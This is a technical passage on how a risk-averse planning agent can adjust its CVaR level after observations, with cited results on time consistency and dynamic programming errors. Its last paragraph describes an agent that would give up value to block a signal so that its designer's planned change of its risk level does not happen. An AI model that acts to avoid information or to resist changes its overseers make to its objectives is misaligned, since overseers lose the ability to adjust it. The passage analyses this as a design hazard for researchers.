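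**A level that changes with the history.** The agent can keep to its original plan by adjusting q after each signal. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe the rule, which uses the imaginary adversary behind CVaR:

new q = old q × (adversary's probability of the signal / its actual probability).

For option A, the adversary puts all its probability on functions 1 and 2, which doubles the probability of the bad signal from 0.5 to 1. After that signal, q also doubles, to 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the agent maximizes the mean and stays with A. The bad signal makes the agent less cautious because the original tail already contained exactly the cases that remain. After the good signal, q falls to 0.

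*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) points out that this is also a form of commitment. It can still save memory. In *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019), the controller commits in advance to how its risk level will change, and then needs to track only the current state and risk level.

The rule is reliable when the agent follows a given plan, but it isn't reliable for finding one. The adversary's weights depend on the policy. The usual algorithm lets the agent pick a different action for each level the adversary might induce, but a real agent must choose one action after each signal, so the algorithm can overestimate a plan's CVaR. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the algorithm predicts a CVaR of 100 but the resulting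 plan has a CVaR of 0, and shows that the loss has no upper limit. Godbout and Durand prove that in some problems no single deterministic policy based on the current state and level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Their result doesn't rule out a single policy that also takes the starting level as an input.

A designer can't use time consistency to decide how cautious the agent should be. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes any policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs nested risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent.

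A designer who plans to revise the level can create the same incentive to avoid information. Suppose the agent maximizes the mean now but will switch to q = 0.5 when the signal arrives. Option A has a mean of 12.5 and B a mean of 12, so the agent would give up as much as half a point to prevent the signal and keep its present level. It is safest for the designer to decide when the agent receives information and when its level changes. The batch method does this for questions by putting a set number of queries to the designer for each batch, whether or not the cautious planner would have asked them.
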